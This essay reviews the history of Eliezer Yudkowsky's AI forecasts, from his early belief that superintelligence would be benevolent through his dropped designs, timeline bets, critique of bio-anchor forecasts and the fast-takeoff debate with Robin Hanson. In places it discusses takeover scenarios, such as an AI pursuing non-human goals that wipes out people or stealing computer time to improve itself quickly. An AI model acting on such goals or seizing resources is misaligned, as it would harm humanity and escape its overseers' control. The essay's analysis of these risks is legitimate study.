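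He doubted Bostrom's approach, giving such "coercions" a 1 percent chance of leading to paradise when the alternative was extermination. If people who enhanced their own intelligence also needed lasting coercions, he put the chance at one in ten thousand.

This reply is right that human values are hard to write down precisely, and that a very powerful machine could turn a small error into a disaster. But this is no reason to think that a machine without those values will find the right ones by itself. Yudkowsky had conceded earlier in the exchange that there would be "a REAL problem" if morality did not bind superintelligences, but he didn't see "any way of finding this out short of trying it".

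He also answered philosophers who hold that an "ought" can't be derived from pure logic because it can only follow from another "ought". He compared this to the argument that a cause can only come from another cause, which would prove that nothing exists. He thought both puzzles, along with consciousness, were mysteries beyond human understanding and probably connected with unknown physics, which gave him another reason to build a superintelligence. In 2008 he said he had been making clever plans around holes in his own understanding.

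### What broke it

Yudkowsky recalls first doubting his early views in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about nanotechnology. Some fellow enthusiasts said that defence against it would be easy and talked about unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attackers had had the advantage over defenders since 1945. By the end of the debate, he had noticed for the first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive.

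Yudkowsky did not re-examine his plans. He decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, which meant hurrying, as he put it, "just like I'd been originally planning to do". By his later account, he already wanted to go as fast as possible and the race with nanotechnology gave him a new reason, though in the Plan that race appears to set the schedule for AI.

Yudkowsky's second doubt came in 2000, when, as he described in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he wondered whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. These people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Institute and would probably rather not die whatever the truth about morality.

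These preferences make the second term of the equation matter. Suppose, for illustration, that building a superintelligence is worth +1 if life has meaning and −1 if it has none, because in the second case the machine kills people who wanted to live. If p is the probability that life has meaning, the advantage of building is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 50 percent. The value of p was irrelevant to the argument only on the assumption that nobody's wishes counted in a meaningless world.

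At this point, Yudkowsky still thought the argument was perfect apart from a small flaw, which he set out to fix by working out how programmers might write a fallback morality into an AI. This began his work on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose makers have deliberately given it goals that are good for people. He later thought his reasons for starting hardly mattered, because the technical work forced him to think about morality in detail.

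He wrote in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that by 2001 he had a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". The plan let him admit a 10 percent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 percent, without ever admitting one large error. The 2001 revision of the *Principles* dates from this halfway stage. In it he wrote that he had once been sure "that superintelligent meant super-ethical", and marked the claim "probably true". He had also been sure that such ethics would amount to kindness and love as humans understand them, and he marked that "unknown".

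The argument finally collapsed in late 2002, when he arrived at the general idea of an optimization process. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admitted that the idea came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write, which included a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thinking. He already had two examples of things that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection. With this third example, he saw that all three steer the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

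On this picture, a mind has a model that links possible actions to outcomes, and a utility function that scores the outcomes. The Plan's decision rule already had both parts, as probabilities and values. Greater intelligence improves the estimates of the probabilities but doesn't determine the values. With a different utility function, the same machinery will steer towards a different future, possibly one without people. The fourth step of the old argument fails because a superintelligence could work out exactly what humans mean by "right" and have no goal that gives it a reason to act accordingly.

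Yudkowsky then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. To the extent that the design was coherent, he thought, the AI would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". In 1997 he had assumed, without realizing it, that any mind that derived a "should" would be bound to follow it.

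Yudkowsky wrote these posts from memory and warned readers about them. People who were present had already corrected him once, he was unsure of the order of events and even of some years, and he said he could not bear to reread his old writing. But the surviving messages support the main story. The 1998 reply to Bostrom states the old belief. In an SL4 message of December 2004, Yudkowsky already called himself mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He blamed the same childhood arguments then as in 2008, so he didn't invent this explanation for the later posts.

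### The designs he gave up

After changing his mind, he also gave up his plans to start programming soon. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he had to say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet". He found this hard partly because people in the field give credit for working code, or at least for claiming to lack only money.

Yudkowsky's designs had changed several times by then. The Plan's model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced new ideas in game-playing and circuit design. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI. He expected source code to be the natural environment for AI, as the savannah was for early humans. Aicore, the planned open-source architecture, would first help people find bugs and later give programs some common sense. He introduced the Flare programming language at the start of this sequence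 and said its purpose might not become clear until the stage of a self-optimising compiler.

The April 2001 note that withdrew the open-source strategy did not mention Flare by name. In 2008 Yudkowsky described the old scheme less kindly, as an open-source "Manhattan Project" built on a soup of self-modifying heuristics, or rules of thumb. After giving it up in 2001, he still wanted to start coding as soon as the Institute had enough money.

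After 2002 he rejected the whole style of design. In the 2004 message he wrote that an AI can be friendly only if its makers use algorithms they understand, fit everything into one theoretical framework and avoid "probabilistic self-modification". A collection of heuristics that rewrite one another meets none of these conditions. He admitted that he missed the days when he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem".

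"Levels of Organization" belongs to the end of the earlier period. When the draft appeared online, a reader named Emil Gilliam remarked that Yudkowsky's view of AI looked very similar to his view of human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that human engineers probably could not build a completely alien mind because they would not understand it well enough. By 2008 he considered this reply an excuse. He wrote that people who don't understand flight suppose a flying machine needs feathers, and that understanding something usually makes it possible to rebuild it in a different shape.

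Another post, *My Best and Worst Mistake*, partly explains why he held such designs to low standards. He had refused to define intelligence because AI researchers kept choosing easy definitions and then announcing success. He had also written off academic AI as "a sick, dead field" and doubted that intelligence had any simple mathematics. These beliefs led him to study neuroanatomy and cognitive psychology, which he did not regret, but they also gave him an excuse for vague reasoning.

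### What he left out

None of these eight posts discusses the dates he had forecast. The closest is *That Tiny Note of Discord*, where his younger self wonders whether someone will invent reliable lie detectors before the singularity, "sometime over the next thirty years". He brings up nanotechnology several times as a danger and as an excuse for haste, but never mentions his forecast that it would probably arrive by about 2010 or asks whether the evidence for that forecast was good. His 1999 forecast came up again in a 2021 comment.

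The timing partly excuses the omission. When he published the posts in September 2008, most of his 2005 to 2020 range was still ahead, as was his midpoint for nanotechnology. The year 2005 had passed, but it had been a hope, not a forecast. Still, 2008 was the year he had named in January 2001, and with three months left in it he wrote that he did not yet know how to build an AI.

The failure of Yudkowsky's designs bears directly on when a superintelligence will arrive, unlike his mistake about whether it would be moral. He had moved the singularity from 2025 to 2008 mainly because he thought he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself, and by the end of 2002 he no longer believed this. He had therefore lost the main support for the earlier date, even if his lower estimate of the necessary computing power was right. He should have expected his own project to take much longer, but not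 necessarily other people's, since he thought a self-improving AI without safeguards was easier to build than a friendly one. The AI researcher Shane Legg concluded in a comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to be first if it tried to solve the harder problem with fewer of the available methods.

Yudkowsky twice came close to criticizing his old dates. In the 2004 message he told another list member that people can't estimate the difficulty of a problem until they know exactly how to solve it, and that being baffled by a problem doesn't entitle them to say how many people it will take. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he wrote that his mistake was "thinking that saying 'best guess' excused anything". He had also offered Samantha Atkins only a best guess in support of his lower estimate of computing power. But he drew these lessons about building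 AI and did not apply them to his own forecasts, so they don't answer the later charge, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career.

### Candour or brand control

The notices read most naturally as Yudkowsky admitting that he had been badly wrong. This fits what he wrote in 2008, that it is far more efficient to admit one huge mistake than many little ones. He was also careful in how he confessed, because he thought it would be too flattering to say he had almost destroyed the world and too lenient to say he had never had any code to run.

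A LessWrong commenter saw the notices as "brand control" and wrote that Yudkowsky had "condemned, deleted, and/or simply refused to release" much excellent work, including short introductions on the Institute's website. Another commenter accepted that *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's 2001 book-length proposal, was obsolete, but said a few people at the Institute thought it contained important points that Yudkowsky had not made anywhere else.

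Candour explains Yudkowsky's disavowal of the moral argument better than brand control does. Someone protecting his reputation would be unlikely to volunteer that his design would have killed everyone, or to spend several posts on how he failed to notice. The charge of brand control is stronger where he deleted texts, because readers can no longer inspect the old claims as they can under a warning label. It also has some force against the blanket notices. One reader of the "different person" notice asked which ideas Yudkowsky had invalidated and what had replaced them, information the notice does not contain.

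In the 2008 posts, he explains why he withdrew his early views on morality and much of his early technical work. But a reader can't tell whether he withdrew the range of 2005 to 2020 because he had found a fault in it or only because he had written it before the cut-off.

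## From naming years to refusing to name them

In 2021, Yudkowsky finally said what he thought was wrong with his early dates. By then he had gone many years without naming a year for the singularity, and he had come to think other people shouldn't name one either.

### How the dates stopped

After the range he gave in January 2002, specific years mostly disappear from Yudkowsky's statements, but his ideas about speed remain. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) recalled asking Ray Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004 why Moore's law should stay on schedule for decades after machines match people. He argued that if the machines think thousands of times faster than humans, they should finish the chip research much sooner. The old calculation that gave 2021 relied on the same reasoning, but here he attached no year to it. Kurzweil replied that faster research by machines was what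 would keep the trend going.

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* organised everything around a deadline of 2010. In 2008 he accepted a bet with no deadline, according to a comment by the reader who made it with him, posted under a 2017 post by the economist Bryan Caplan. The reader paid him $10, and Yudkowsky will pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligence that does not share human goals and the world survives. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (2016), he imagined running a government and setting up a secret AI project on an island, where the researchers would still be working "to an unknown deadline".

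Yudkowsky made this a general argument in 2017, in the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Some researchers wanted to put off work on AI safety until human-level AI looked close. He answered that there would never be a sign of its approach that everyone accepted, because people who can't see how to build something feel much the same about it whether it is fifty years away or two. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Both men were leaders in their fields, and people with less expertise have even less to go on.

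Yudkowsky had tried a version of this on a panel of well-known AI researchers who mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. One said that programs scoring 50 to 60 percent on a test of common-sense language understanding would not reach 80 or 90 percent. A breakthrough a few months later fell short of 80 percent, and Yudkowsky gave the researcher credit for leaving a margin.

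In the essay he admitted that he could not predict the future in detail and made "the far stronger positive statement that nobody else can do it either". He thought that people could rarely time a big development more than a year or two ahead. The cases of Wright and Fermi support only the narrower claim that "I can't see how to do it" is poor evidence of a long wait. The essay leaves out an opposite case from his own history. In January 2001 he felt that he could see how to do it, which turned out to be poor evidence that it would happen soon.

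### Three factors and one graph

Yudkowsky wrote the 2021 text, a long dialogue published on 1 December, in response to a report that Ajeya Cotra had produced in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Cotra used several biological quantities, such as the computing power of a human brain and the total computation performed by all the brains in evolutionary history, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the world. She then worked out when someone could afford it. According to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance of such an AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

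Yudkowsky argues in the dialogue with imaginary versions of earlier forecasters, beginning with Hans Moravec in 1988. He takes Moravec to have predicted human-level AI for about 2010, a reading that other people dispute. He tells Moravec that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which rises steadily and is easy to graph
- how much people know about minds and algorithms, which is much harder to measure
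- how much computing power it takes to build a mind at any given level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing"

Human-level AI becomes possible in the first year in which

computing power available ≥ computing power required, given what people know that year

The left side rises and the right side falls, so the two should cross at some point. Yudkowsky therefore thinks people can predict that human-level AI will eventually arrive. To predict the year, they would need to know the level of the right side and how steeply it falls.

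A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that computing power doubles every two years, which is a factor of about 10^0.15 a year, and that researchers have one major insight per decade. Treating all this progress as smooth,

years to wait = log₁₀(shortfall today) / (0.15 + 0.1 × log₁₀(saving per insight))

The shortfall is the computing power a mind would require with today's knowledge, divided by the computing power available today. If the shortfall is a factor of a million and each insight cuts the requirement to a tenth, the wait is 24 years. With a shortfall of a trillion, it is 48 years. With a shortfall of a million and insights that each cut the requirement to a thousandth, it is about 13 years. All three cases use the same hardware graph and pace of insight, so the third factor alone moves the date by up to 35 years.

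Cotra and Moravec tried to fill this gap with facts about biology. Yudkowsky replied that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody thinks human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. We know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that this comparison is useless. He thinks we would find the comparison of computing power just as useless if we knew how brains and future AIs use computation.

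He kept one of his old arguments about the brain, the comparison with a spreadsheet on a very slow processor, which had helped move his date to 2008. It reappears in the dialogue, and he is still confident that a mind could run on less computing power than a brain uses, but he no longer thinks this helps predict when someone will build one. This is his clearest correction of his early forecasting, and it applies directly to the reasons he gave in 2001.

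Yudkowsky has his imaginary opponents at Open Philanthropy object that if biological estimates tell us nothing about timing, he has no grounds for calling their date too late. He answers that "there's some justice to that" and separates two claims. The first is that the method tells us very little, and the second is that their dates happen to be too late on his own view of AI. So he does have an opinion about timing, but it can't come from the three-factor argument.

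Part of his criticism has held up well. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander traced most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed that better algorithms made training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but later data from the research group Epoch AI put the gain at about 200 percent. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing power was growing by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. At that rate, it grows by a given factor in a little over half the time. With Epoch's numbers, the forecast from an updated version of the model moves from 2043 to about 2030.

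In the dialogue, Yudkowsky had objected to this number. He argued that if better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, then someone using the methods of 2006 and about fifty times the computing power should be able to match any AI result of 2021, which he found absurd. At Epoch's rate of a threefold gain each year, the factor over those fifteen years would be about 14 million. That rate comes from more recent data and may not apply that far back, but Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's rate was much too slow.

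The same history counts against Yudkowsky's advice about Cotra's whole model, which was to "chuck it out the window". Researchers did measure algorithmic progress, and once they corrected that input and a few others, the model gave a date that many people in the field find plausible. Yudkowsky also suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stop bringing much improvement not far beyond GPT-3, and he expected new methods to make Cotra's calculation obsolete. Alexander judged that no such shift had happened by 2026 and that progress had mostly followed the measured trends. But he credited Yudkowsky with concluding that 2050 was too late. Either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought, or people would find something better before then, and so far it looks like the former.

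### The "teenaged futurist"

In a section of Yudkowsky's dialogue headed "1999", Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, points out that "a certain teenaged futurist", meaning Yudkowsky, had also made predictions. The line paraphrases a real comment on the draft. Yudkowsky agrees that it is fair to bring this up and quotes his 1999 forecast of seed AI in 2020 and nanowar before 2015.

Another character complains that the young man did not even give a probability distribution. Yudkowsky answers that almost nobody did in 1999 and that it is unreasonable to hold people to standards their community had not yet developed. He adds that his younger self at least despised "pretended dignity", so he could be plainly wrong and notice it instead of hiding behind a wide, respectable range.

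This excuse is weaker than it looks, because he gave probability intervals for nanotechnology only a few months after the 1999 forecast, and in October 2001 he gave a probability range for the singularity. He knew how to state a distribution, but that range was much too narrow. In the dialogue he mentions neither the range nor his forecast of 2008, both of which were bolder than the prediction he quotes.

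He mentions 2005, the year he had hoped for, and recalls a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005". He partly defends the hope, because for all he knew in 1999, six years of very hard work might have been enough. He now thinks his mistake was to treat Moravec's estimate as relevant at all, when the correct answer was "I don't know."

He refuses to use his youthful mistakes as evidence that other people's forecasts will fail. He calls this the "Argument From Reckless Youth" and finds it distasteful, because someone who got a thing wrong has no right to conclude that nobody else can do better. That reasoning is sound, but elsewhere in the dialogue he accepts that the failure of earlier biological forecasts is a reason to doubt new ones, though a good enough argument can overcome that doubt. His own forecasts also used estimates of the brain's computing power, so they belong with Moravec's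 among those failures. He half admits this when he tells a later character that the trick "also didn't work when a certain teenager tried it", and then asks the character to ignore that part.

### Should he have given numbers anyway?

Yudkowsky gives three reasons in the dialogue for withholding a date. He calls naming years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", he fears that "my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions", and he worries about the effect on other people's mental health. He then concedes that his behaviour seems to reveal "a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050".

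A LessWrong user replied the following May in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), comparing Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can predict when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. To build a track record, a forecaster has to make clearly worded predictions in advance, with probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck.

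This objection has force mainly because Yudkowsky claimed to be ahead of other forecasters. Had he claimed only that nobody can time AI, he would have had no obligation to give a date. But he had written of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had taken six years earlier, referring to Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Nobody can check this claim without knowing what he would have predicted six years earlier, so the objection succeeds against his boasting and makes his refusal to give dates look too convenient.

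His fear about bad numbers could mean two things. Perhaps a number would poorly express what he feels, in which case publishing it with a warning does little harm, because readers can discount it. Or perhaps naming a number changes how he thinks afterwards. The second reading fits his wording better, because he worries about what happens if he tries "to put weight on them". That is a real drawback, but he could write the number down for later scoring and leave it out of his planning. The LessWrong user also asked how he could know his intuitions were any good without testing them, and cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that people get better at stating probabilities with practice. Practice on three-year questions may not help much with thirty-year ones, as the user partly admitted, but it would at least show whether someone is badly calibrated at short range.

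Yudkowsky's early record shows that he could produce bad numbers, but not that his intuitions were better than those numbers. A wider range would have helped in October 2001. Someone who spread their probability evenly over the hundred years from 2001 to 2100 would have put the chance of no singularity by the end of 2020 at 80 percent, compared with Yudkowsky's roughly 5 percent.

Yudkowsky does answer the general advice to widen one's range, though. A character in the dialogue insists that anyone who might be wrong should adopt a more spread-out distribution, and therefore a later date. Yudkowsky asks about someone whose median is 50,000 years away. That distribution is extremely spread out, but with a constant chance per year it gives human-level AI only about a 1.4 percent chance of arriving in the next thousand years, so it is very confident that AI won't arrive in that time. Uncertainty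 therefore does not automatically favour later dates. This is a good reason to reject other people's medians, but not to withhold his own.

His worry about mental health is a reason to be careful about how he announces a date. It is somewhat inconsistent with his telling the public that they will probably die, which the user noted he was already doing.

### Bets since 2017

Yudkowsky has still put money or a probability on a few claims with specific dates. The best known is his January 2017 bet with Caplan on whether AI will end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth on that date.

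Alexander described this as even odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". That would be right if money earned nothing in the meantime. If Yudkowsky could earn a return of r a year above inflation for thirteen years, he would break even when

100 × (1 + r)¹³ = 200 × (1 − probability that AI ends the world by 2030)

At a return of 3 percent, this gives a probability of about 27 percent. At 5.5 percent, it gives zero. Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

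Even inferring a probability of 27 percent from the bet probably reads too much into it. Yudkowsky explained in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one of them that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and that he wanted to use Caplan's streak of winning bets to help the world survive. He warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance", though he found it telling that survival to 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask for. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports that a man named Greg Colburn accepted the same terms for $250 in 2026. With less than four years left, the break-even probability at the same 3 percent return is about 44 percent, so taking the bet now is a much stronger claim than it was in 2017.

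A better test came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a similar claim 8 percent. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, proposed scoring the forecasts in bits, where a forecaster gains one bit for having given the actual outcome twice the probability the other did. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if AI won gold and lose about an eighth of a bit if it didn't. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and according to a later comment Christiano confirmed the result.

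This was a modest success. Both men had thought the event unlikely, though Yudkowsky gave it a higher probability than Christiano did, and Christiano said that neither of them had thought about it very carefully. On the same scale, Yudkowsky scored four bits worse with his range from October 2001 than the imaginary forecaster who spread probability over the whole century.

### What he and Soares say now

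In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They treat its eventual arrival as predictable but its date as unknown. In an online supplement to the book, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they write that the date is a "hard call" they don't pretend to be able to make. Superintelligence might take another ten years, they write, or a breakthrough might come tomorrow. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years.

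They support this with other people's forecasts. In 2021, the Metaculus estimate for the first general AI was 2049. It moved to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had put the chance of AI winning the Olympiad gold medal by 2025 at only 2.3 percent. These examples show that forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. They are weaker evidence that nobody can forecast AI, since a good forecaster could correct for errors that keep going in one direction.

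MIRI has been a little more specific. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, written in late 2024 or after, it says that it would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years and would be surprised if it took more than twenty. It admits that these figures don't come from a formal method. It also reports Yudkowsky's guess that developers still need zero to two innovations as significant as the transformer, the design behind systems like ChatGPT.

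This window is close to the one Yudkowsky gave in October 2001, if each is measured from when it was written. He put 90 percent of his probability between about four and nineteen years ahead. MIRI has far better evidence, since it can point to programs that converse, write software and beat people at Go, whereas Yudkowsky had a design on paper and no code. But he gave percentages, while MIRI's "surprised" could mean a chance of 20 percent or of 2 percent. That will make it harder to say how wrong MIRI was if superintelligence has not arrived by the mid-2040s.

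## Belief in a fast takeoff after 2002

As Yudkowsky gave up his dates, he still expected a fast takeoff, and he defended the idea at length in 2008, 2013 and 2021. But his view of how it would happen changed. In 2001 he imagined his own small team designing a seed AI. Twenty years later he thought that much cruder methods might be enough, and that a company far richer than the Institute might use them first.

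### A forecast as well as a precaution

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky pointed out that "conservative" can mean opposite things. A conservative forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a conservative futurist assumes that AI will take months or years to pass human ability, while a conservative designer of friendly AI assumes weeks or hours. The designer should also assume that the AI has its own nanotechnology and can rewrite its own goals, and that nobody will get a second chance after a serious mistake.

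A planning assumption like this doesn't have to be likely. It is worth making if

chance of a fast takeoff × harm that preparing would prevent > cost of preparing

Yudkowsky gave the example that, by strict arithmetic, a 0.1 percent chance of an AI with power over billions of lives should count for as much as the certainty of an AI that controls traffic for a few million drivers. A delay of ten or twenty years hardly affects this comparison. An engineer who designs for trucks that never come has not made a mistake, and in the same way, even a slow takeoff would not show that it was a mistake to assume a fast one.

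Assuming a fast takeoff can still make a designer's task too difficult. If people can watch an AI improve over several years, they can find and correct errors, but a designer who plans for a takeoff lasting hours can't rely on that. Yudkowsky conceded that sufficiently conservative assumptions would make the problem impossible. He advised designers not to give up too early, because a large safety margin might take less work than they expected.

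But he was also making a forecast. A few pages later he wrote that he pictured an "ultrarapid takeoff" partly out of caution and partly because "I think it's actually the most likely scenario". His default scenario was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology about as fast as physics allows. The fast takeoff of 2001 was therefore more than a safety margin. Because it was a claim about speed, the missed dates don't refute it, but evidence about how AI systems improve is relevant to it.

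### The debate with Hanson

In November 2008, about two months after the posts on his early mistakes, Yudkowsky began a long debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts along with a debate they held in person in 2011. Both men assumed that machine intelligence could transform the world, but they disagreed about whether one small project could get far ahead of everybody else.

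Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and stay hidden until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for working with computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, together with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen very early what computers could do, and he had a skilled team that used its own tools to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more big ideas would have saved the project, because he thought most tools also need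 "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson then listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. One factor is how "lumpy" the design is, meaning how much its quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. If designs are lumpy, a team with one deep insight can win by a wide margin. Leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on suppliers all reduce the margin. He noted that one form of life seems to have wiped out every rival on Earth, but that success was much less uneven in farming and industry, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

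Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A mouse helps an engineer work but does very little to improve the brain that designs the next mouse, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code improves the designer itself. Hanson was unsure what "recursivity" meant and didn't see why AIs would build up advantages faster than people with tools.

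Yudkowsky's main evidence for a lumpy design came from biology. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. Only some of it concerns the brain, which limits how complicated the inborn design of a human mind can be. The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is much smaller still, yet humans build nuclear reactors and chimpanzees don't. He inferred that a modest change to a mind's design can greatly widen what it can do. If so, a small team might find such a change.

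This argument limits how long the finished design is, but not how hard it is to find. A short password can take a very long time to guess, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to ours. The genome also leaves out everything people learn after birth, including what earlier generations worked out. Hanson relied mainly on this second point. In a post praising Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, he endorsed the lesson Lenat had drawn from Eurisko, the program Yudkowsky had once used as a model. Lenat had concluded that people overrate architecture and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If knowledge is most of what makes a mind useful, even a brilliant design provides only a small part of what its owner needs.

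Hanson also took seriously a route to AI that needs no theory of intelligence, in which people could scan a human brain in detail and run the copy on a computer. Progress depends on scanning technology and a great deal of computing power, and many firms can buy both.

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, match part of what each man expected. The program that defines such a model is fairly short, and one general design can learn to translate, write software and prove theorems. This supports Yudkowsky's view and is strong evidence against entering knowledge by hand. But the models learn these skills from an enormous body of human writing, so Hanson was right that an AI needs a huge amount of content, though wrong about how people would supply it.

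### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to replace the historical analogies with a question about rates of return. If an AI uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, how much does it gain, and how much more does it gain by reinvesting that gain? He listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things that people would like to know but probably can't.

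He explained the problem with a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split further atoms. The number k is how many new neutrons one neutron leads to on average. For an AI, we can let k stand for how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. Then

total improvement = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A very small increase in k near 1 can therefore turn a process that dies out into one that doesn't.

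The speed of the process also depends on how long each round takes. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled only every two minutes, because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to give a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky applied the same distinction to AI. An AI that can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, can reinvest its gains at once, while one that needs new chip factories has to wait for them. A takeoff in hours requires both a high return and very short rounds.

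Yudkowsky described three possibilities. The first, a "fizzle", happens if each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work. On a logarithmic scale, a million units of work might produce an improvement of 6, and reinvesting those 6 units raises it to about 6.000003. In the second, "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI then speeds up growth gradually, and each AI contributes only a tiny part of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. In the third, the "explosion", k is well above 1 and one system gets far ahead of the others.

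Yudkowsky argued for an intelligence explosion mainly from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he inferred that better brains had not become drastically harder to evolve. He added that all the growth since then had come from people who could not use its results to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent changes to itself. He called his one-line summary of evolution "incredibly oversimplified", though he thought a more careful analysis reached about the same conclusion.

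The evidence from evolution counts against a fizzle below the human level. It is weaker evidence about progress beyond that level, because no animal has surpassed human intelligence and engineers may find different steps easy or hard than evolution did. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could calculate k for an AI as Enrico Fermi had for uranium. He asked each side to write down its curve of returns, so that people could at least rule out some curves by checking them against history.

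### AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the exchange with Christiano

Yudkowsky thought that events between 2015 and 2020 were evidence against Hanson's view. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, added only a little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in computer Go. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists expected. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 handled many tasks that nobody had specifically designed it to do.

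AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised Yudkowsky as well. He had bet against AlphaGo in 2016 and lost. In his debate with Hanson, he had argued that AI designs would generalise and scale at least fairly well without a lot of special work for every subject. Looking back in late 2021, he wished he had stressed that this was a lower bound. His reaction to the two systems suggests that he had half forgotten this himself.

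In September 2021, Yudkowsky said that events had landed further from Hanson's position than his own had been, and called this "a case of me being wrong". The mistake he admitted to was treating a lower bound on AI's performance as a best guess, which made him too cautious, the opposite of his mistake about dates. The lower bound itself still stands when AI exceeds it.

Yudkowsky said it in a long online conversation with Paul Christiano, his later opponent in the Olympiad bet, about *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay Christiano had published in 2018. Christiano also expects superintelligence. His "slow" takeoff means that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates of 3 to 4 percent a year, doubling takes about twenty years, so even the slow version would bring faster growth than any in economic history.

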